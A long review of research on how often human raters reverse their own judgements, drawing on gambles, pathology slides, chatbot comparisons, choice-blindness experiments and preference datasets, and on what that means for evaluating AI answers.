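Researchers also check how well each marker's choices fit the pooled scores. A poor fit can reveal a marker who is clicking at random, but a marker with consistent but unusual preferences will also fit poorly. Researchers still have to show a marker some of the same pairs again to learn how often that marker reverses a choice.

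### People choosing between the same gambles

Experiments on gambles are closer to AI comparisons in that people choose whichever of two options they prefer, and usually neither choice is officially correct.

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave people the same 100 choices on two occasions. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, report that there were 80 participants. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, state that people commonly change their answer on 15% to 30% of repeated choices, and cite half a dozen experiments in support, including Orme and Hey's.

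They also describe a 1998 experiment in which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden gave 92 people 45 pairs of gambles to choose between, each presented twice. In 40 of the pairs, each gamble had something in its favour. People changed their choice the second time in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4%, which implies an error rate of about 0.10 in the simple model. In the other five pairs, one gamble was plainly better, usually because it gave a slightly higher chance of the best prize and a slightly lower chance of the worst. People picked the worse gamble in only 13 of 920 choices, or 1.4%.

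People made few mistakes on these five pairs, even though the plainly better gamble was mostly not much better. The average winnings of the two gambles usually differed by less than in the other 40 pairs. People could be very consistent about a tiny advantage as long as they didn't have to trade it against something else. Raters may therefore find it easy to choose between two AI answers that are identical except that one corrects a date, and harder to choose between two with large and opposite strengths.

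In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had people make the same choices between gambles many times. In their first experiment, 155 people chose between 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session. Any two of a person's choices on the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people chose between 72 other pairs 12 times, over three days within a week, and the match rate was 76.0%. These figures leave out the few people who failed simple attention checks, so they slightly overstate consistency.

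Spicer and colleagues suspected that people might switch choices because of the gambles they had just seen. To test this, they repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different order. The order made no difference to consistency, but choices matched less often when more rounds came between them.

Practice made people more consistent without making their choices better. In the first experiment, participants became less likely to pick the gamble with the higher average winnings and increasingly chose whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome. That rule is easy to apply the same way every time, which may be why their choices became more consistent.

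Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, found that the noise in people's choices faded with repetition for some and stayed high for others. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people the same 15 sets of gambles five times, without telling them how any gamble had turned out. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that all fitted one strict ranking, nearly twice the share in the first. Some of the remaining switches may have been between gambles that people liked equally, rather than mistakes. About a quarter of participants behaved throughout as though they had a stable ranking, but for roughly half of these people the ranking had to include ties.

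### How far these rates apply to AI answers

The two AI results are at opposite ends of the range. For the gambles, the kappas below assume that people chose each side about half the time.

| What people judged | Interval | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| History scripts, three verdicts | 12 to 19 months | 56% | About 0.34 at most |
| Personalised AI answers | 3 days | 68% | About 0.4, depending on ties |
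| Gambles, three sessions | Up to a week | 76% | 0.52 |
| Skin biopsies, five classes | At least 8 months | 67% | 0.57 |
| Gambles, one session | Minutes | 81% | 0.61 |
| Skin biopsies, invasive or not | At least 8 months | 88% | 0.74 |
| PD-L1, 50% cut-off | Day 1 to day 2 | 91% | 0.83 |
| PD-L1, 1% cut-off | Day 1 to day 2 | 96% | 0.87 |
| Scientific AI answers (SciArena) | At least 2 weeks | 94% | 0.91 |

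Measured by kappa, SciArena's graduate researchers were more self-consistent than pathologists answering a yes-or-no question midway through a training course. They may have been that consistent, since many of their pairs could have had an obvious winner. But they judged longer, messier material and waited longer between judgements, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Until then, someone planning a benchmark with careful raters and no ties would do better to expect self-agreement of perhaps 75% to 90%, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 in the simple model.

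Even this range is a guess, because some differences between the tasks should make comparisons of AI answers more consistent and others less. Pathologists and examiners have to remember where one category ends and the next begins. If their sense of that boundary shifts, they will change some verdicts even though the slide or script looks the same to them. A rater comparing two AI answers can see both and needs no such boundary, so comparisons should be more consistent. But there is usually a fact about whether a tumour is invasive, and two careful readings should both lead towards it. A rater choosing which answer they prefer may have no comparable fact to guide them.

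Gambles don't have this advantage either, but they consist of a few numbers and take seconds to judge. A long report has many more details that a rater might notice on one reading and miss on the other. Raters are also more likely to remember a report than a gamble, which would hide some of the resulting reversals.

Higher stakes might make raters more careful, but none of these studies varied the stakes. Spicer and colleagues played out one of each person's choices for real money, and people still changed their choice on about a fifth of repeats. No patient's treatment depended on the skin biopsy study, so those pathologists may have taken less care than they would at work.

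Experience does less to prevent inconsistency than one might hope. Of the 187 pathologists in the first round of the skin biopsy study, 60% had interpreted such biopsies for at least ten years, and 86% were at least moderately confident in their assessments.

Feedback may be the most important difference between practising a skill and repeating a task. The gamblers never learned the outcomes of their choices, and they became more consistent by relying on a simple rule. Arena voters learn which models wrote the answers but not which answer was correct. If raters' self-agreement rises over a long project, they may be getting better at judging answers, or they may have found a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

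## Why close and complex comparisons get different verdicts

People reverse their choices between gambles and their diagnoses of the same slide, so reversals on AI answers may not need a separate explanation. The standard explanation is that the two options were close and a person's impression of each varies a little from one occasion to the next. This explains many reversals, but it works less well for long, many-sided answers, because one answer can be much better than another and still be hard to recognise as better.

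### How impressions vary

Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that one person who compares the same two things on successive occasions doesn't always give the same verdict. He concluded that the impression a thing makes can change from one occasion to the next. For example, a linguist might admire o3's account of its measurements on Monday and skim past it on Thursday.

Each answer then has a typical perceived quality, *S*, and a spread around it, σ, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. The rater picks whichever answer makes the better impression at that moment. If both impressions follow bell curves, the chance of picking answer 1 is

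P(1 over 2) = Φ((*S*₁ − *S*₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions. A rater in a generous mood thinks better of both answers, which makes *r* positive and a reversal less likely. Contrast has the opposite effect, because a very good answer can make its neighbour look worse. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting samples, so he set *r* to zero for them.

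### From the quality gap to the reversal rate

The Bradley-Terry model uses a curve with much the same shape. If *d* is the quality gap between two answers, the rater picks the stronger one with probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). The error rate is then 1 − *p*, so the earlier formula for reversals becomes 2*p*(1 − *p*), which varies from pair to pair.

| Quality gap *d* | Chance of picking the stronger answer | Expected reversal rate |
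|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (neither is stronger) | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

If all of SciArena's pairs had the same gap, its reversal rate of at most 6% would imply a gap of at least 3.4.

A leaderboard gap doesn't belong in this table because it doesn't show how consistent individual raters are. When two models have equal ratings, every rater may be wavering, or half may firmly prefer one model and half the other. Thurstone meant his law mainly for a single observer, and thought it safe to extend to a group only if prejudices about particular features didn't divide the group.

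People choose more consistently as the gap between two options grows. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, analysed the choices of 327 students, who each made 155 choices among items such as a restaurant meal, a clothing voucher, a wildlife refuge and sums of money. Each student then repeated ten choices that had fitted their overall ranking. They switched 9% of these, less often when the two items were further apart in the ranking.

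They also repeated every choice that had conflicted with their ranking, and reversed 61% of them. Only about 7% of all choices conflicted, so a random sample of repeats would have shown roughly 13% reversals, provided the ten repeated choices that agreed with the ranking were typical. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences were also less stable than strong ones, though that sample was small.

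Raters may reverse their verdict on a near-tie through no fault of their own. If two answers are equally good and the rater has to pick one, even a perfectly careful person would be expected to reverse half the time.

These reversals also do little harm if the aim is just to pick a good answer. The average quality lost per verdict is the quality gap between the two answers multiplied by the chance of picking the weaker one. It is 0 when the gap is 0, 0.27 when the gap is 1, 0.24 when it is 2 and 0.14 when it is 3. The average loss is largest at moderate gaps, although reversals are most common when the gap is 0.

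### Why better models make closer pairs

Suppose one model makes a serious mistake in 40% of its answers and another in 10%, independently of each other. In 42% of pairs, exactly one answer contains a serious mistake, which gives the rater a good reason to reject it. If the rates fall to 10% and 3%, only about 12% of pairs have this difference. In most of the rest, the rater has to choose based on style, emphasis or detail. Comparisons don't always become closer as models improve, since a new model may be far ahead of its rivals, and harder questions can bring the mistakes back.

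*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to rank the work of one strong model. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or advising a client on the terms of a merger, aiming for an excellent, good or intermediate standard on six qualities, including precision and depth of analysis. When 51 practising lawyers compared the answers, they preferred the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time.

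On the Bradley-Terry curve, that 66.9% success rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.7. If every lawyer had the same 66.9% chance of success on every pair, they would reverse their verdicts on 44% of repeats. The true reversal rate could be much lower, because some of the lawyers may have firmly preferred the answers that were supposed to be worse. Yang and colleagues made the comparisons hard on purpose. Some other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, had produced pairs on which an LLM judge picked the intended winner up to 90% of the time.

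### What closeness leaves out

The effect of the gap *d* depends on how noisy the rater's impressions are. If a rater's impressions of long reports vary twice as much as their impressions of short ones, a gap of 2 between long reports has the same effect as a gap of 1 between short ones. The reversal rate for a gap of 2 then rises from 21% to 39%, even though the difference in quality is the same.

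Thurstone's model allows an ambiguous item's perceived value to vary more from one judgement to the next. The Bradley-Terry formula behind chatbot leaderboards has no term for this spread, so it treats a confusing pair and a close pair alike. Several features of complex work could plausibly increase the spread.

### Mistakes that raters notice only sometimes

Suppose answer A is more readable than answer B but contains a serious mistake. A rater who notices the mistake picks B, and one who misses it picks A. If the rater notices it with probability *q* on each reading, independently, the reversal rate (the chance that two readings give different verdicts) is 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is 50% when *q* is 50%, and 9.5% when *q* is either 5% or 95%.

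Greater length could therefore raise or lower the reversal rate. Adding two thousand words around an obvious mistake may make raters' verdicts less consistent. If the mistake becomes so hard to find that no rater notices it, the verdicts become consistent again, but they are wrong.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, from 29% of those two points off to 55% of those four points off. If every error had a 44% chance of being caught at each check, the experts would change their verdicts on 49% of the errors when they checked a second time. That rate would be lower if everyone catches certain errors and nobody catches others.

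Verdicts differ partly because people don't read every sentence. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who skimmed AI answers or looked for keywords instead of checking the argument, and who had difficulty spotting contradictions. A rater who skims may notice a faulty sentence on one reading but miss it on another, and so reach a different verdict.

There is little evidence that length itself makes this worse. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged whether an AI model's answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. For seven of the questions, the answer had a false conclusion attached to sound reasoning.

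| Length of the AI answer | False answers rejected | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 20% |

When answers were short, people were no more likely to reject false answers than correct ones. They did best with medium-length answers. But there were only seven false answers, two or three at each length, so one unusually tricky question could have produced much of the pattern. The longest text had only 150 words.

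Raters may also misjudge how much length affects them. The raters in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* named length as a main cause of their uncertainty, but they disagreed no more on long texts than on short ones and reported about the same confidence in both. The texts were at most 6,000 characters long, so this is weak evidence about how length affects raters judging a report with 17 reference files.

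### Fatigue and haste

Tired raters might read less carefully, which would make their impressions noisier. They might also fall back on habit, which would make them more consistent. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The labels were positive, negative and neutral, plus two for unclear cases. Agreement among the three students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people do when they label out of habit.

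Some of the decline in agreement may have come from the students working apart, not from tiredness. On the 901 tweets that all three labelled within the same minute, kappa was 0.98. On tweets they labelled more than a day apart, it was 0.65, and the later batches were spread over many more days. The software didn't show the students one another's labels, but since they labelled so many tweets at nearly the same time, they may well have been sitting together and talking.

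No student labelled the same tweets twice, so self-agreement could not be measured and may have changed differently. A cleaner test of fatigue would randomly place the same repeated pairs, unannounced, at the start of some sessions and the end of others.

It is easier to explain how haste could make raters inconsistent than to show that it does. The questions and answers in Sage's hard set averaged 1,911 tokens (words or pieces of words) per comparison. To estimate the cost of human labelling, Feng and colleagues assumed a speed of 260 tokens a minute, or over seven minutes per comparison. At that speed, a rater with only two minutes could read little more than a quarter of the material, and might read a different part each time.

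The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could take 20 minutes over a comparison, but half of their comparisons took less than two minutes. They may have judged partly by length, since the answers written to a higher standard were usually longer. To check, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the stronger ones and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length.

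That estimate assumes that the better answer gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter, and longer legal work may really be better. But a lawyer who judges by length will rarely reverse a verdict a month later, because the longer answer is still longer. If haste leads lawyers to judge this way, it could hide inconsistency as well as cause it.

Kingsley found that the students' slower choices were more likely to conflict with their rankings, even after allowing for the gap between the items. The students probably hesitated because the choice was hard, and giving them less time would hardly have helped. Comparing quick verdicts with slow ones therefore doesn't show how haste affects them. Researchers would have to set time limits at random to find that out.

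### Expertise and learning

SciArena's experts were far more consistent than the personalisation study's participants, but the two groups judged different material. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* offers a fairer comparison because its experts and non-experts judged the same texts. Its 25 raters read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person used. Ten of the raters were psychologists or communication experts, and the other fifteen were teenagers, parents and teachers. Each dialogue went to one rater from each of these five groups.

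Each rater labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again. Krippendorff's alpha between a rater's first and second labels averaged 0.51 for the experts and 0.39 for the rest. With this many people, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It could still reflect something other than expertise, such as age or motivation, because researchers can't randomly assign people to become psychologists.

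Even the experts changed many labels when they rated the texts a second time. Across all raters, 65% of the labels stayed the same. Raters kept "flattery", which is easy to point to in a text, 75% of the time, but they kept "liking" only 41% of the time, often replacing it with the more specific "labelling". They also worked faster the second time, at 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, and felt more certain, although they found the work more demanding.

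To test whether the second set of labels was better, the researchers used each set to teach language models the task. The second set gave slightly better results. With 30 examples, one model's overlap with the raters' labels on the other dialogues was 0.521 using the first set and 0.536 using the second. But the same raters had supplied those test labels after a group session that clarified the instructions, so the second set may have matched them better because the raters had settled into shared habits, good or bad.

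A person's preferences can also become more consistent with practice, even without new knowledge of the subject. Kingsley estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in students' valuations fell from about $640 at the first choice to $330 by the tenth and $300 by the last. His formula assumed a steep early drop, but the raw share of conflicting choices also fell as the students went on. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, report the same trend in a large set of such choices, along with faster responses.

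If raters of AI answers also become more consistent with practice, long comparisons are a problem because each rater completes so few. A student can choose between a meal and a voucher 155 times in one sitting, but a professional who needs an hour per pair may judge only a handful of reports in total, all before their choices become consistent.

### Criteria whose weight changes

A rater can notice everything in both answers and still reverse their verdict on a second reading, because the weight they give each quality varies. Suppose o3's answer is 2 points ahead on explaining its method, and Claude's is 2 points ahead on accuracy. The linguist gives method 55% of the weight on average and accuracy 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between readings. On average, o3 leads by 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.2 points. Shifting 10 percentage points of weight from method to accuracy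 reduces that lead by 0.4 points, which puts Claude ahead. If the weights follow a bell curve, the linguist picks o3 on 69% of readings and reverses on 43% of repeats.

Now suppose o3 leads by 0.2 points on both criteria. The average gap is the same as before, so closeness alone doesn't distinguish the two pairs, but here changing the weights can't reverse the verdict.

Weights may shift partly because of the items a rater has just read. After scoring the Estonian texts a second time, one rater said in an interview that several subjective texts in a row had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next. Similarly, someone who has just read three answers with false citations may pay more attention to citations in the fourth.

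An unusual case suggests that people can see the same things in a text and still interpret them differently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries between segments, depending on the myth, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions.

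In one myth, when the expert gave a passage a new function, it was usually the function of a neighbouring passage, which suggests that the expert was choosing between two functions that both partly fitted. Time can't explain the difference between the results for boundaries and functions, since both came from the same readings. Unfamiliarity with the categories can't explain it either, because the expert devised them. The changes also weren't concentrated in a few hard passages, but were spread at least as evenly as random changes would be.

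This result comes from one person, and choosing among seven functions is harder than deciding whether a segment starts at a given line. Still, a rater of AI answers could similarly notice the same wrong month on both readings but change their mind about how much it matters.

### Separating complexity from closeness

All of these mechanisms are compatible with a simpler theory, in which complex comparisons produce more reversals only because the answers happen to be closer. Verdicts alone can't refute this theory, because in Thurstone's formula a small gap with little noise can give the same probabilities as a large gap with a lot of noise. Researchers need another way to measure the gap.

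In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) paid people to choose phone plans for a customer with a known budget and data use, so every pair of plans had a correct answer and an exact saving. Three of their example plans show how complexity and closeness can vary separately. The costs here are for a customer who uses 12 gigabytes a month.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total cost |
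|---|---|---|---|
| X | $11.00 | $3.45 | $52.40 |
| Z | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 |
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 | $64.35 |

Choosing plan X over Y is easy because X is a dollar cheaper per gigabyte and its fees are only five cents higher. Plan Z saves more than X, but the customer has to weigh a fee $21.05 higher than Y's against a $34.20 saving on data. Shubatt and Yang measure difficulty by dividing the net saving by the sum of the absolute differences in fees and data costs, so a lower ratio means a harder comparison. For X against Y, the ratio is 11.95 / 12.05 = 0.99. For Z against Y, it is 13.15 / 55.25 = 0.24, so this comparison is harder even though the saving is larger.

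Each participant made 50 choices, ten of them on repeated pairs. They reversed their choice on about 5% of repeats when the ratio was near 1 and more than four times as often when it was lowest. This relationship was unchanged after controlling for the exact saving, so closeness in value can't explain it. Careless participants can't explain it either, because Shubatt and Yang assigned the pairs at random. In choices between gambles, reversals rose from 16% to nearly 30% as the trade-offs got harder, even though the repeats came straight after the originals.

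This is good evidence that trade-offs cause reversals on their own, but it's less clear how far the finding applies to AI answers. The customer's data use fixed how much each price mattered, so participants had trouble adding up the pros and cons, not deciding what mattered. A rater comparing two reports has to do both, without any prices.

Researchers could control the gap between two AI answers by planting mistakes. They would copy a sound answer, make one figure wrong in the copy, and write short and long versions of both answers with the same two figures. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) used planted mistakes to test automated judges. GPT-4o found fewer of them in longer texts and in the middle of a text, while length affected a reward model less. In a study of people, each rater would judge the pair again after at least two weeks and say each time which mistakes they had noticed. If only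 closeness matters, the reversal rate should depend on how serious the mistake is, not on how much text surrounds it.

To test trade-offs, the researchers would also give the faulty answer a clearer explanation in half of the pairs, and make its mistake more serious to keep the overall gap the same. Other experts could estimate the gap beforehand, for instance by judging how long each answer would take to correct. Their estimates would be imperfect, but they wouldn't depend on the verdicts being tested.

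Such a study would need about 100 pairs per condition to distinguish reversal rates of 21% and 39% reliably, and about 290 to distinguish 20% from 30%. It would need more if each rater supplied several pairs. With four conditions and ten minutes per reading, the 290-pair version would take nearly 390 hours.

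## Whether an unstable verdict expresses a preference

When researchers plant a mistake in one of two answers, they know which verdict is right. Most comparisons of AI answers have no known right verdict, so the simple error model assumes instead that the rater has a settled preference on every pair. But some raters may form a preference only when asked, and others may vote without one.

### Three readings of a reversal

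Suppose the linguist picks o3's answer in March and Claude's in April. Perhaps the linguist preferred o3's answer throughout and picked Claude's by mistake, after misreading something.

Or perhaps the linguist had no existing opinion and formed one each time from whatever stood out, which was o3's account of its method in March and Claude's figure of 31 months in April. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference.

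Or the linguist may have had no opinion and clicked only because the page required a vote. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to the human judgements that developers use to train AI models. They argue that researchers should find out whether a response expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

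| Reading | Judging the same pair again | Rewording the question | Averaging many verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Occasional reversals | No effect beyond the usual slips | Recovers the settled preference |
| Preference assembled on the spot | Few reversals if the same things stand out, more if the setting changes | Shifts verdicts in a direction that depends on the wording | Recovers whatever that wording and layout bring out |
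| No preference | Reversals on about half of repeats | Verdicts change as often as on a plain repeat | Approaches an even split |

These differences can be hard to see in real raters. A rater with no opinion may repeat every verdict out of habit, and a rater who firmly believes that two answers are equally good may often reverse their verdict if there is no tie option.

Two verdicts per pair can't show whether a rater who reverses made a slip or had no preference. Suppose a rater reverses on 20% of repeats. The rater could have a settled preference on every pair and an error rate of 11%, or could never slip but have no preference on 40% of pairs and guess on those. A third verdict doesn't help, because all three would match on 70% of pairs in either case. With four verdicts, the rater who slips would split two against two on 6% of pairs, and the rater who guesses would do so on 15%. Even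 then, what looks like guessing might come from pairs the rater finds almost equally good, rather than from having no preference.

Repeat studies limit how common non-attitudes can be. If guessing caused every reversal, raters would have no preference on about twice as many pairs as they reversed. For SciArena's experts, that is at most 12% of pairs. For the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, it could be as high as 64%, or about 28% if they called ties on the second visit as often as in the main data. The true shares could be higher if people remembered their guesses and repeated them.

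### Failing to notice a swapped choice

In choice blindness experiments, a person chooses between two options, and the experimenter secretly replaces the chosen one with the other. People often miss the replacement and explain why they chose the option they had rejected, which may be a reason to doubt that their original choice expressed a real preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of domains.

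In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset released by Anthropic. After each of ten choices, participants saw a new page with one answer by itself under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to write a reason. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

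Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and did not detect the other 182 (91%). One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus, the "morning star". The next page showed the rejected answer, which mistakenly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

But "undetected" here means only that the participant didn't object. In 42 cases the participant's stated reason described the swapped-in answer, as in the Lucifer example. In 71 it was too vague to match to either answer. In the remaining 69 it fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, so these participants apparently remembered something about their choice and either didn't read the new page carefully or didn't bother to object. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire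 afterwards.

The experiment also made swaps easy to miss. The answers were at most 500 characters long, and participants couldn't see both answers side by side when giving their reasons. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance, so many of the pairs were probably close or uninteresting to them. Wu reports that participants in earlier experiments noticed 13% of swapped photographs of faces but 33% to 50% of swapped answers about moral and political attitudes. People may keep better track of choices they care about, although these experiments also differed in other ways.

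Language models decided whether each written reason counted as a detection. This was simple to classify because the participant had to say outright that the page showed the wrong answer, and two independent model raters agreed on every case. Wu accepts that more human checking would strengthen the result.

The 91% measures how well people monitor their own choices. It is not a reversal rate, because nobody judged the same pair twice. The linguist could overlook a swap and still pick o3 every time the original pair appeared. A rater with an excellent memory could also catch every swap, then reverse half of their verdicts a month later. Wu lists repeat judgements as future work.

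The experiment also does not show that raters' recorded labels are wrong, because a real labelling platform doesn't swap the answers after the click and so records the one the rater picked. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but keep quiet produce the same corrupted training data as people who don't notice, but this applies only if a swap happens. Wu's separate experiment, which trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels, measures the damage from wrong labels but not how common they are.

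Failing to notice a swap may also change what a person thinks. Taya and colleagues note that people can come to like the swapped-in option more straight after the choice. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports an experiment in which people answered a questionnaire, were shown their answers with some altered, and later filled in a memory questionnaire. Their later answers differed from the originals for 70% of the statements with an undetected alteration, compared with 19% of the unaltered statements. For the altered statements, the change was nearly always in the direction of the alteration. So people can be fairly consistent when nobody interferes and still accept a false account of what they said.

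Choice blindness weakens raters' stated reasons as evidence of settled preferences. People can give sensible reasons for a verdict they never gave, so a rater's sensible reason for a real verdict may also have been worked out after choosing.

### Different scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate their responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which people didn't see. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

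Both datasets contain scores for single items, not comparisons. A rater might score o3's answer 87 one day and 54 another, but score Claude's 20 points lower both times. The scores would then change while the preference stayed the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues found near-repeats using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical. They set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

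Many of these pairs were not true repeats. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 had identical responses, so people may have had good reason to score the others differently. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9% for 43,933 pairs at the same thresholds. PRISM's opening questions, each sent to up to four models, produce roughly that many pairs of responses, so the higher rate may mainly show that people score different models' answers differently.

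Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 with the same question, response and model. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The non-attitudes included one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100, on three occasions, for the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The constructed preferences included another person's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A person could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

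Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for differing by at least 15 points, so the cases show that large differences occur but not how often. The researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, which helps explain why they labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes.

The slider may have caused some of the differences. Kirk and colleagues found many scores of exactly 50, where the slider starts, so the greeting's middle score may not have been a judgement. After the first question in a conversation, PRISM showed people two responses from the same model together. If the two were identical, a person might have scored one and left the other at 50.

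Kirk and colleagues had found another 44 cases of one person scoring identical responses, which were not selected for large differences. The median difference was 1 point and the average was 5.8. When different people scored identical responses, their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. But in nearly all the same-person cases, the identical responses appeared on the screen together, so the differences show how precisely people use the slider and are little evidence of whether someone would give the same score two weeks later.

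### Rewording a harmful request

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of similar requests, each scored by up to 100 people. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. The requests in some pairs may therefore have been written to differ in harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In a pair about a school's records, for example, one request asks about grades and the other about a wider range of personal details. About 106 of the 240 pairs counted as inconsistent come from raters who scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues expected a sensible person to do.

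The other three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only the wording differed. Scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of these observations, but the share varied greatly:

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
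| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The average scores for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points. If the requests are equally dangerous, we would expect this gap if raters formed their preferences on the spot and one wording alarmed them more than the other. One person scored the two versions 100 and 0. Individual scores for the app requests also varied widely, but the averages hardly differed, which looks more like slips or guesses. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters could reasonably have disagreed.

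### The harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Here they measured inconsistency within a theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeats. They divided the variance of a rater's scores for all requests on the theme by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within the theme as across all requests.

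But requests on the same theme can differ a lot in harm, so a rater who notices those differences may get a high ratio and count as inconsistent. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the others, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. The measure may be partly responsible, because a severe rater who scores everything on a serious theme close to 100 has little room to vary within that theme.

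Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the lower-ratio, more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 requests, and drawing only from the higher-ratio half flipped it on 11. Together that is 28 requests, or about the reported 18.6%. Leaving out the less consistent half therefore seems to flip about 11% of verdicts, though drawing from a random half would probably flip some close ones too. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

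### When scores and comparisons disagree

People can also contradict themselves by choosing one option and giving the other a higher score. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this finding to a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic. The finding is a problem for the idea that people have settled preferences, because choosing and scoring should reveal the same preference.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested the two formats on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. People scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The scores and comparisons matched for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

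| Result from scores and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatches involve a tie, partly because of the scale. With seven possible scores, two answers often get the same score even if a rater would prefer one of them in a direct comparison. Opposite winners are rarer, but they make up about a third of the pairs that had a winner in both formats. Overall agreement was not far above the 33% expected if the formats were unrelated, which gives a kappa of about 0.11.

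Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities when scoring answers than when comparing them, especially when the answers are close. In one example, the people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the answers penalised that density. This fits the idea that people assemble a preference from whatever stands out, but Bansal and colleagues collected the scores and comparisons independently, so some of the conflicts may be between different people.

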